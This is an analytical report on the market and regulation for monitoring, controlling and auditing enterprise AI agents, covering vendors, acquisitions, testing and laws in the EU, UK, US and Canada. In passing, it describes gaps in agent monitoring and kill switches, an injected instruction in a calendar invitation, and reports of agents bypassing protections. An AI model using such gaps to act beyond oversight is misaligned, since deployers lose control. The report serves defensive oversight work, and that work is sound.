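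Compliance software traditionally gathered evidence about a company's ordinary controls, such as proof that it had closed former employees' accounts. Help Net Security's *Drata brings visibility, control and auditability to enterprise AI agents* describes a product that monitors and controls AI agents. Drata's sensors find agents, match each to an owner, compare every action with a policy and block violations before they happen. The software stores the decisions in a tamper-evident record for auditors and customers. Drata calls this a new security category, though most of the functions also appear elsewhere in the table.

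### Start-ups, security companies, platforms and auditors

Start-ups such as Zenity and Straiker make security products only for agents and usually try to support several platforms. This suits a retailer whose support agent runs on one platform and whose programmers use coding agents from another company. However, Otto (2026) explains in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that a product connected through a platform can enforce its rules only as far as the platform allows. If the platform reports a refund only after it happens, Zenity can't stop it. Arcjet avoids this by putting its check in the customer's application, but the customer's programmers then have to connect every path to the check.

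Security and identity companies sell agent monitoring as an addition to products that the customer already has. Okta has 19,000 customers and presents agents as one more kind of identity to manage. A retailer that already uses Okta for its employees would have one less supplier to check. However, vendors can claim broader coverage than they demonstrate. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) claims coverage of all ten risks on OWASP's list but illustrates four. Some of the illustrations are recommendations and records, which help the customer but don't stop an attack.

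CrowdStrike has also added a "kill switch" for agents. According to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*, the switch can stop an agent through a gateway, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. It will later be able to end the program directly on an employee's computer. Until then, an agent already running on a laptop might still be able to delete local files.

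The platforms that agents run on offer monitoring as a setting or a paid service. Microsoft's Prompt Shields scans prompts and documents for injected instructions, and a preview version can also scan the results that some tools return to an agent. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails filters content and personal data, and Google's Model Armor screens prompts, answers and agents' interactions. The Agent Security Index notes that the Amazon and Google services also work with other companies' models. These products are often the easiest to install because the agent's traffic already passes through the platform.

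Compliance and audit firms have more experience with evidence, and with the people who ask for it, than with attacks on language models. Vanta, a Drata competitor, is buying Pillar Security, a start-up that finds, tests and protects agents, to gain expertise in these attacks. Schellman and BSI sell audit opinions rather than software.

Buyers can't easily compare prices. In October, the Agent Security Index found no public price for 38 of the 62 tools that were not purely open source. Open-source products made up over three-quarters of the listings for tool gateways and record-keeping tools, but 8% of those for run-time security. The retailer could therefore try a gateway for free, but would probably need quotes from several vendors before it could budget for monitoring.

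### Acquisitions and funding

Check Point (2025), an Israeli network security company, announced on September 16, 2025 that it would buy Lakera, whose software screens prompts, answers and tool calls. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* estimated the price at $300 million. In its annual results, Check Point (2026) reported paying about $190 million in net cash. Press estimates of private deals can be far off, but the net cash figure may also exclude part of what the sellers received.

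In the same wave of acquisitions, according to CTech, SentinelOne also bought Prompt Security, Tenable bought Apex, and Cato Networks bought Aim, whose researchers discovered EchoLeak. The acquisitions continued in 2026.

| Announced | Buyer | Firm bought | What the firm sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Run-time screening and testing | About $190 million, net cash |
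| February 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Finding agents and checking their configuration | Not stated |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Adversarial testing | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Record-keeping and monitoring | $400 million, reported |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Adversarial testing | $95 million, reported |
| November 2026 | Vanta | Pillar Security | Finding, testing and protecting agents | Not stated |
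| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Finding and monitoring agents | About $700 million |

Some of these deals are still pending. CrowdStrike expects to complete both of its purchases by the end of January 2027. F5, which sells systems that manage and secure traffic to applications, expects to complete the Zenity purchase between January and March if regulators approve.

Sources differ on Zenity's price too. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* counts $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. F5's figure of about $700 million excludes Zenity's cash and debt and the shares meant to retain its staff, according to *F5 kauft Zenity für rund 700 Mio. Dollar und setzt auf KI-Agenten-Sicherheit* on the German stock-market site AktienCheck. Those exclusions could explain most of the gap. On either figure, Zenity's value rose quickly from the $500 million at which investors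 valued it in August, when it raised $125 million. F5 had already bought two other AI security firms, CalypsoAI for $145.2 million and SurePath for $50.1 million.

F5 argues that the purchase would combine Zenity's ability to identify what an agent should be doing with F5's ability to stop traffic that Zenity can't reach. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, gives the example of an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. The combined product would let the agent read the invitation but block the harmful action. This division of labour is sensible, but so far it is only planned. F5 also plans to train Zenity's models of normal behaviour on data from its customers' traffic, so the retailer should ask which of its data that would include.

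Start-ups have continued to raise money. Alspach reports that Straiker announced $64 million in June 2026 and that Reco, which also sells agent security, announced $30 million in February. Aurascape raised $50 million and Pillar $9 million in April 2025. Investors may push a vendor towards a sale.

An acquisition can leave customers with a product that nobody maintains. Palo Alto Networks acquired LLM Guard, an open-source scanner, when it bought Protect AI. The Agent Security Index lists the scanner as archived since July 9, 2026 and no longer maintained. This risk deserves particular attention in record-keeping, where half the tools in the October index had been acquired or were about to be, compared with 7% of tool gateways and scanners. A retailer that wants to keep audit records for several years should be able to export them in a format that another product can read.

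### How large is the market?

Much of the money in AI security announcements has little to do with agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler, a cloud security company, for $43.9 billion. The four prices in the table add up to about $1.4 billion, or 3% of that deal. The roundup's October edition (2026) presents Proofpoint's $6.3 billion purchase of Varonis as an AI security deal, though the deal is also meant to improve access controls and prevent data loss more generally.

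The Zscaler deal is also forecast to expand CrowdStrike's "total addressable market" by more than $185 billion. This term means what a company could earn if every possible customer bought its products, so it is far above actual sales. The forecast presumably comes from CrowdStrike, which has to persuade its shareholders that the purchase is worthwhile. It also covers all of Zscaler's products, so it can't serve as an estimate of the market for agent monitoring.

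RTTNews' *F5 To Acquire Zenity For Around $700 Mln; Raises FY27 Revenue Outlook* (2026) reports that F5 expects about $20 million in revenue from Zenity in its current financial year. F5 would own Zenity for six to nine months of that year, which implies annual revenue of roughly $27 million to $40 million. The price of about $700 million is roughly 18 to 26 times that revenue.

Zenity, one of the best-known firms in the field, still has modest sales, and F5's price for it depends mostly on growth that F5 hopes for. F5 expects Zenity to add at least one percentage point to F5's own revenue growth in each of the following two years. F5 benefits from an optimistic forecast, but shareholders will be able to compare it with the results.

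### Can a monitoring vendor be independent?

The platform that runs an agent can see more than any outside monitor because it handles the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. It can also stop a run directly. But it has the most to lose by reporting failures, because each one gives customers a reason to leave. OpenAI, for instance, took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and no outsider could make it report sooner.

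Agent developers publish little that would let customers judge the safety of their products. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes a university project that collected information on 30 agent systems. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 gave no data from third-party testing. Some of these developers may have run good tests without publishing them, but customers can't rely on results they haven't seen.

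Platforms have reasons to monitor well, since a large leak would probably hurt Microsoft more than admitting a flaw. The retailer should therefore turn on the platform's protections, which are already in the right place, but it shouldn't treat a clean report from the platform as independent evidence.

An outside vendor has no stake in the agent's reputation, but it needs its own product to look effective. Frequent alarms make the subscription look worthwhile and a missed attack makes the product look useless, so the vendor has a reason to count every blocked action as a success, even when the action was harmless. It may also depend on the platform for its information and miss whatever the platform leaves out. CrowdStrike has arranged to run its monitoring inside Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which should give it a closer view, though Anthropic still controls that environment.

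Acquisitions can also end a vendor's independence. One example is OpenAI's deal to acquire Promptfoo, which makes open-source tools for attacking models and agents. By OpenAI's count, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use these tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI will build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running agents. OpenAI has promised to keep the existing tools open source, so anyone can inspect the attacks or run them on a competitor's model. But a retailer that uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI agent and a rival's would be relying on a test that one of the two competitors maintains. Running a second tool from another maker would be a simple precaution.

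Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz in March 2026, so when a customer uses Wiz to check agents on Google's cloud, Google owns both the platform and the tool that checks it. Wiz's findings about Google therefore need the same outside check as Google's own, though shared ownership doesn't mean that Wiz will hide Google's faults.

Adam Markowitz, Drata's chief executive, argues that "the security wave never starts with the platform vendor", and names CrowdStrike and Wiz as companies that grew by securing other firms' technology. History supports his claim that new security products start outside the platform vendors, but a platform vendor can later buy the companies that make them, as Google did with Wiz.

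Compliance companies also have a conflict of interest. If Drata both monitors the retailer's support agent and compiles the evidence that the monitoring works, it is reporting on its own performance to the auditor. So neither Drata nor Vanta could be the independent auditor for a customer whose agents it monitors. The retailer would still need a firm such as Schellman, and that firm shouldn't rely on Drata's record alone.

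### What outsiders have tested

Most public statements about these products come from the companies that sell them. In its announcement, for example, Check Point says Lakera detects over 98% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 0.5%, but it doesn't describe the test. The Agent Security Index doesn't yet provide independent test results, because its listings are labelled "Lab: pending".

The testing company SecureIQLab announced a larger comparison in March 2026. *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 scenarios for testing products from up to 20 vendors, with results planned for August. Eight of the scenarios check whether a product lets harmless text through. Products lose points if they block an attack without recording it, which makes sense because the customer's staff would have nothing to investigate. Most of the scenarios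 concern text that enters or leaves a model, so a good score would be weak evidence that a product can stop an agent from issuing a wrongful refund.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributes AIRQ, a rating of 100 agents, to independent researchers. But Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) shows that Adversa AI led the project. The company sells agent testing and run-time security, so it gains customers if agents look unsafe. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the method is open for others to check.

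In the rating, 37% of the agents did well on logging but poorly on controls that prevent or limit harm. Another 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitor was likely to react. If these findings are right, a record-keeping product would add little safety to many agents. The rating also found independent verification for only 17% of the defences it credited to the agents. In its announcement, Adversa AI restates this as 83% of vendors' security claims that "cannot be independently verified", which is a stronger claim because a defence that nobody has verified may still be verifiable.

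Tests of monitoring products also have to distinguish the attacks that the product stops from those that the model refuses on its own. AMTSO, a standards body for security testing, asks testers to record the two separately in its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). Suppose the retailer plants 100 malicious tickets with the monitor switched off, and the model refuses 80. With the monitor on, 5 attacks succeed. The vendor could advertise that 95% of attacks failed, but the monitor stopped 15 of the 20 that would otherwise have worked, or 75%. The retailer can ask for this comparison during a free trial and repeat it whenever the model changes.

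## Do regulators require audits of deployed agents?

As of early December 2026, no general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada or the United States appears to require companies to have their deployed agents independently audited. Several rules require logs or monitoring, but the few that require an independent audit mostly apply to the developers of the largest models. One narrow exception is New York City, which requires an independent audit when employers use software to choose among job applicants.

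These rules differ in whether they bind the developer or the deployer, and in whether they require logs, monitoring or an independent audit.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Logs or monitoring | Independent audit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developers' duties | Developers of high-risk systems | Both | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | December 2027 or August 2028 |
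| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | Companies that use high-risk systems | Both | No | Same dates |
| EU and UK data protection law | Any company that decides how to use personal data | Regular security tests and evidence of compliance | No | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Incident reports | Yes, every year | January 2028 |
| California SB 813, early version | Developers that seek certification | No | Voluntary certification | 2025 bill |
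| California AB 1405, early version | AI auditors | No | Registers auditors but orders no audits | 2025 bill |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls | Yes, but voluntary | September 2026 |
| New York City's hiring law | Employers | No | Yes, for bias only | In force since 2023 |
| UK financial rules | Regulated firms, including deployers | Monitoring and controls | Only if the regulator orders a review of a particular firm | In force |
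| Canada's model-risk guideline | Banks, insurers and similar institutions | Monitoring | Independent review, which can be in-house | May 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties on logs and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems. An agent's status depends on what a company uses it for, not on how autonomously it acts. The high-risk category covers AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. The retailer's support agent answers complaints and pays refunds, which are not on the list. If the retailer also used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments, or to score its clerks' performance, the agent would probably be high-risk.

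A listed use can be exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because the agent only converts applications to a standard format. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that ranks applicants almost certainly does so.

A deployer can also take on the developer's duties by accident. If the retailer takes a general-purpose agent that wasn't high-risk and uses it to rank applicants, the Act treats the retailer as the system's "provider", its term for the developer.

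Suppose instead that the retailer buys an agent designed to rank applicants. Article 12 requires the developer to make the agent automatically log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For a hiring agent, the developer largely decides what to log, so the log could omit details an investigator would need.

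Article 14 requires the developer to design the agent so that people can oversee it, override its results and stop it. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 72 requires the developer to keep collecting and analysing data on the agent's performance after sale. Some of this data may come from deployers.

Article 26 requires the retailer itself to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The retailer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the national authority. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

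Six months of logs would have been enough to find the Medicare intrusion. But if the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the retailer may control few of the logs.

#### When an outsider has to check

For most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer assesses its own product and declares that it complies. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must examine some biometric systems, mainly when the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing approval process, which generally also involves an outside assessor.

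Even then, the assessor examines the developer's product before it goes on sale. If a deployer later gives the agent an overly broad credential, the system needs a new assessment only if that change counts as a substantial modification.

#### The postponed dates

The EU delayed these duties before they took effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on July 27. The law moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

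Systems already on the market by then generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. This could be hard to apply to agents, because a supplier might replace the model several times a year and somebody will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

Some deployers will also have to assess how a system could affect people's rights before they use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until January 15, 2027. The deployer will complete the template itself, notify the national authority of the results and update the assessment if relevant facts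 change. The process resembles a risk assessment more than an audit, because nobody has to test the agent.

### Data protection law

Since the support agent isn't high-risk, the retailer's most important existing duties probably come from data protection law. The EU's GDPR and its UK counterpart require companies to protect personal data, test their security measures regularly and be able to show that they comply. These rules cover an agent that can look up 2 million customers, but they allow the retailer to do the testing itself.

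Under the same law, when a vendor processes personal data on the retailer's behalf, their contract must allow the retailer, or an auditor it appoints, to audit the vendor. The retailer doesn't have to use this right, but it should know about it before accepting a certificate instead of an audit.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has begun to apply these rules to agents. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), written for the ICO, states that organisations developing, deploying or integrating consumer-facing agents must be able to show how they comply "on an ongoing basis". An assessment made only at launch would probably not satisfy this. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. It has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments,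 including reports that some agents bypassed protections.

### Rules in the United States

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The framework also covers cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the developer's own use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

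Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the yearly audit examines whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. But Akerman points out that the law doesn't let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. The auditor determines whether the developer follows its own protocols, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

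The Illinois law doesn't apply to companies that only deploy agents. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law covers companies that train "frontier" models, which use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The audit requirement applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue is exempt because it trains no such model. The vendor of its agent is also exempt if it built the product on another company's model. Few models exceed the computing threshold today, though Crowell cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

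California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but in July 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no independent audit requirement in either state. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some injury claims.

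AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. The early versions of both bills did not require companies to have their deployed agents audited. Legislators have since amended both.

#### The White House accord and a draft federal law

President Donald Trump signed an accord on AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

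The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It may lead to more outside scrutiny of the companies behind many agents, but it requires nothing of their customers. If one of the six companies stopped using an outside auditor, the accord would give the retailer no legal claim against that company.

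A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would deal with agents more directly. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that agents acting for consumers on large online platforms would owe them fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act in their interests. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* adds that the consumer's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, which is much the same as what an access auditor looks for. But the bill is only a discussion draft, and it wouldn't cover the support agent, which acts for the retailer.

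#### Hiring software in New York City

New York City does require audits from some deployers. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before using software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

If the retailer used an agent to rank applicants for a shop in Manhattan, it would probably need this audit. But the auditor could complete it without examining any credential or tool call, so the audit could find that the agent selects men and women at equal rates and miss that it sends every applicant's file to an unauthorised recipient.

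### Banks, insurers and other financial firms

Financial firms are already using agents under close supervision. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents don't represent the whole sector.

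On October 19, 2026, the FCA published observations of good and poor practice, based on its supervision and its work with firms testing AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) covers AI in general but includes some advice on agents. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents and to set up accountability and escalation routes before deploying them. The FCA also warns that human review can create false comfort.

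The FCA found weaknesses in how some firms test AI and approve its use. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that these weaknesses led to gaps in "auditability and documentation". However, Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA's publication creates no new regulatory expectations and that firms should act in proportion to their risks. A bank wouldn't break a rule just by lacking a list of its agents, but it might struggle to convince a supervisor that it controls them.

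In a speech the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. To report near-misses, a bank would need monitoring software that records the dangerous actions it blocks as well as those that succeed. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents. This presumably means that an approval should lapse when its conditions change, for instance after a model update.

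#### The FCA's page on agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on November 24, 2026, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that regulated firms must show they understand an agent's autonomy, its risks and the controls needed to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". This comes close to requiring monitoring, because a bank can hardly control a payment agent in real time without watching what it does.

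The duty falls on the deployer, so a bank and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. If they break existing rules, the FCA can fine them, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* notes that a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. Payment services, financial advice and credit broking may all require authorisation. The retailer would need to check whether it needs authorisation before letting its support agent arrange credit, but not before letting it issue refunds.

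The FCA doesn't generally require an independent audit of agents, but it has long had the power to order a particular firm to commission a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. If the FCA doubted a bank's control of its payment agent, it could use this power without waiting for an AI law.

In November, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, opened a consultation on further guidance about cyber risk. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance would cover detection, response and assurance but introduce no new rules. The regulators can also oversee a few suppliers directly. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the Treasury has named five more companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector, though oversight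 covers only particular services.

#### Canada's guideline on model risk

Canada's bank and insurance regulator has written a guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect on May 1, 2027. It treats AI systems as models, including those bought from suppliers, so it would probably cover an agent that assesses insurance claims. Under the guideline, each institution should keep an inventory of its models, rate their risks, monitor them in use and have them reviewed by people who did not develop them.

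These reviewers can work for the same bank, so the guideline doesn't require an outside audit. They may also need new skills. Reviewers of traditional models check how accurately a model turns data into an estimate, such as a borrower's chance of default. Someone reviewing an agent also has to find out what its credentials allow it to do and whether the bank can revoke them.

### Four UK regulators on personal agents

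On November 16, 2026, the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint letter to ministers about personal agents, which act for consumers, for example by shopping or managing subscriptions. The regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their coordinated work and a statement of what they expect from firms bringing these products to market.

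Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, describes an open letter as warning companies to talk to regulators early. The letter does contain that warning, but it is addressed to the chancellor and three other ministers and doesn't create a new duty for companies. Loosemore quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators expect firms to meet existing requirements before launch and to check later product changes against them. For instance, an update that lets an agent act without asking its user could change which rules apply. The letter also asks businesses planning commercial relationships with agent providers to contact regulators early.

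The DRCF regulators have discussed records of agents' actions but have not made them compulsory. Their joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that an earlier DRCF paper, from March, said agents should produce auditable records. But the paper also said that it shouldn't be taken as an indication of policy. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that some respondents to another DRCF study called for traceable logs of agents' actions.

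Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK about a week after the letter. The UK version can't read bank statements at first, but it can make purchases and chase refunds, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). After discussions with the competition regulator, Meta amended its consumer terms. It also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO, which gives the regulator ongoing information about a deployed agent, though Meta supplies it.

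The retailer may soon receive tickets that Muse wrote. The FCA asks financial firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has authorised it to do and who is liable for mistakes. The retailer would benefit from asking the same questions, because its support agent might otherwise send a customer's personal details to software not authorised to receive them.

### Should independent audits be compulsory?

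Supporters of compulsory audits argue that companies shouldn't be the only ones checking their own claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its controls work. Akerman says that California's and New York's laws require safety plans but have no clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow them. According to Uuk, three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament have asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to verify developers' claims.

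These arguments are mainly about developers but also apply to deployers. The survey that SecureWorld described suggests that companies overestimate how well they limit their agents' access, and an outside auditor could find some of the unnecessary access before an attacker did.

Existing law also depends heavily on somebody discovering the harm. Suppose a faulty agent will cause customers $1 million in losses unless the company that deployed it spends $200,000 on repairs, and the chance that anyone will trace the losses to the company is only 10%. A fine equal to the losses has an expected cost of $100,000, so the company saves money by not fixing the fault. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to make the repair worthwhile. A good audit makes discovery more likely, so a smaller fine would be enough.

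Several regulators may also share responsibility for one agent. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how an agent that works across platforms can come under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once, which exposes gaps between these laws. An audit could cover the whole system, though legislators would first have to decide which regulator receives the report.

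One argument for relying on existing law is that broad principles let firms adapt to fast-moving technology. FCA guidance gives this as the reason the regulator doesn't plan extra AI rules. The Mills Review, an official review of AI in retail finance, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, recommending neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform (Freshfields, 2026). UK Finance (2025) argues that regulators shouldn't introduce new regulation or guidance prematurely, and that any they do introduce should address specific points of genuine uncertainty. UK Finance represents banks, which would have to pay for compulsory audits, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

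Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the FCA's restraint sensible but says governance becomes harder when people merely approve what AI systems decide. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers. He accepted that the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, because tools that give general financial information rather than individual advice currently fall outside it.

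A bigger obstacle is that methods for testing an agent's behaviour are still immature, as the six cyber agencies acknowledge. A legislature that made audits compulsory now would have to either prescribe test methods that could soon be outdated or let auditors choose their own, which might produce reports that can't be compared. Annual audits would also go out of date whenever a supplier changed the agent's model.

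This objection is much weaker for audits of permissions and records. An auditor can test a refund limit or measure how long it takes to revoke a token without an agreed measure of good behaviour, and most of the results still hold when the model is replaced. New York City's law suggests that legislators can require an outside test once they have chosen a specific harm and a way to measure it.

Lawmakers could start with agents that move large sums or can read many people's sensitive data, and require outside tests of their access limits and records. Smaller deployers could run the same tests themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a size threshold, requiring yearly independent audits only of very large online platforms and search engines. A threshold based on what an agent can do would suit agents better than one based on company size, since a small payment firm's agent might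 move more money than a large retailer's.

The FCA could try this approach without a new law. It could order skilled-person reviews at a few banks that let agents make payments, then publish what the reviewers tested, what they found and what each review cost.

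## Are corporate buyers and insurers asking for audits?

Corporate buyers increasingly ask suppliers how they control their agents, and some negotiate a right to audit them. But no company appears to have publicly required an independent agent audit or a certificate before buying. A few specialist insurers assess an AI system before they cover it. Other insurers exclude AI from some policies or are still working out how their existing wording applies to agents.

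The best evidence of demand is what companies pay for and put in their contracts, because both require them to give something up. Surveys by public bodies are weaker because, although the organisers have nothing to sell, respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers may make the firm look better than it is. Surveys and customer data from security vendors are weaker still, because vendors profit from signs of demand and choose what to publish.

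### What companies have bought

Purchases so far are clearer evidence of demand for monitoring than for audits. Zenity alone probably earns tens of millions of dollars a year from customers who want to find and monitor their agents. No comparable figure exists for independent agent audits. The known holders of AIUC-1 certificates are mostly vendors, so their spending shows what they expect buyers to want. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes enterprise buyers as starting to ask how vendors handle security, which is a much weaker demand than requiring a certificate before they buy.

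Companies rarely publish their contracts, so some buyers could have this requirement even though there are no public examples. But vendors would have good reason to advertise such a customer. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) names Cisco and Revolut among the companies whose employees use ElevenLabs' technology, though this isn't evidence that they asked for the certificate.

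Some financial firms want a common baseline for suppliers. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said contract talks with AI suppliers were slow because some suppliers knew the rules for regulated firms better than others. Several suggested the Bank could bring both sides together to agree on minimum standards. Such standards could reduce the need for each bank to run its own audit, or give auditors the same criteria.

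### The Bank of England and FCA survey

The most useful survey by public bodies is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on October 26. It covered 196 firms, 105 of which answered the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

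Most of these agents have limited powers. Agents supported decisions at 80% of firms, carried out actions within preset rules at 46%, and needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, gave agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year. The retailer's support agent already issues refunds of up to $200 without approval, which few of these firms expect to allow within that time.

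The survey also asked how firms satisfy themselves that their AI systems work properly. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. The Bank and the FCA found that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party systems they considered highly important.

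Some press reports left out the contracts. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the Financial Times, describes the 81% as relying mainly on suppliers' assurances. But a contract could include a right to audit the supplier, so a bank that sends in its own auditors every year could be among the 81%. The two figures add up to 105%, so if they describe the same firms, at least some firms combine deep understanding with assurances and contracts.

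The reported figures are correct, but they show a need that audits could meet, not demand for independent audits. Most of these firms depend on systems they don't understand deeply. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that 54% had difficulty applying their usual model checks to vendors' models and 49% had difficulty overseeing third-party systems. Firms with these difficulties might hire an auditor, but they might also buy monitoring software, train their own testers or accept the risk. Many have evidently accepted it for now, since the systems are already in use.

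A bank may also want an audit and be unable to get one, because a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave its supplier has little power to insist. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54% of those supplier relationships, and firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving.

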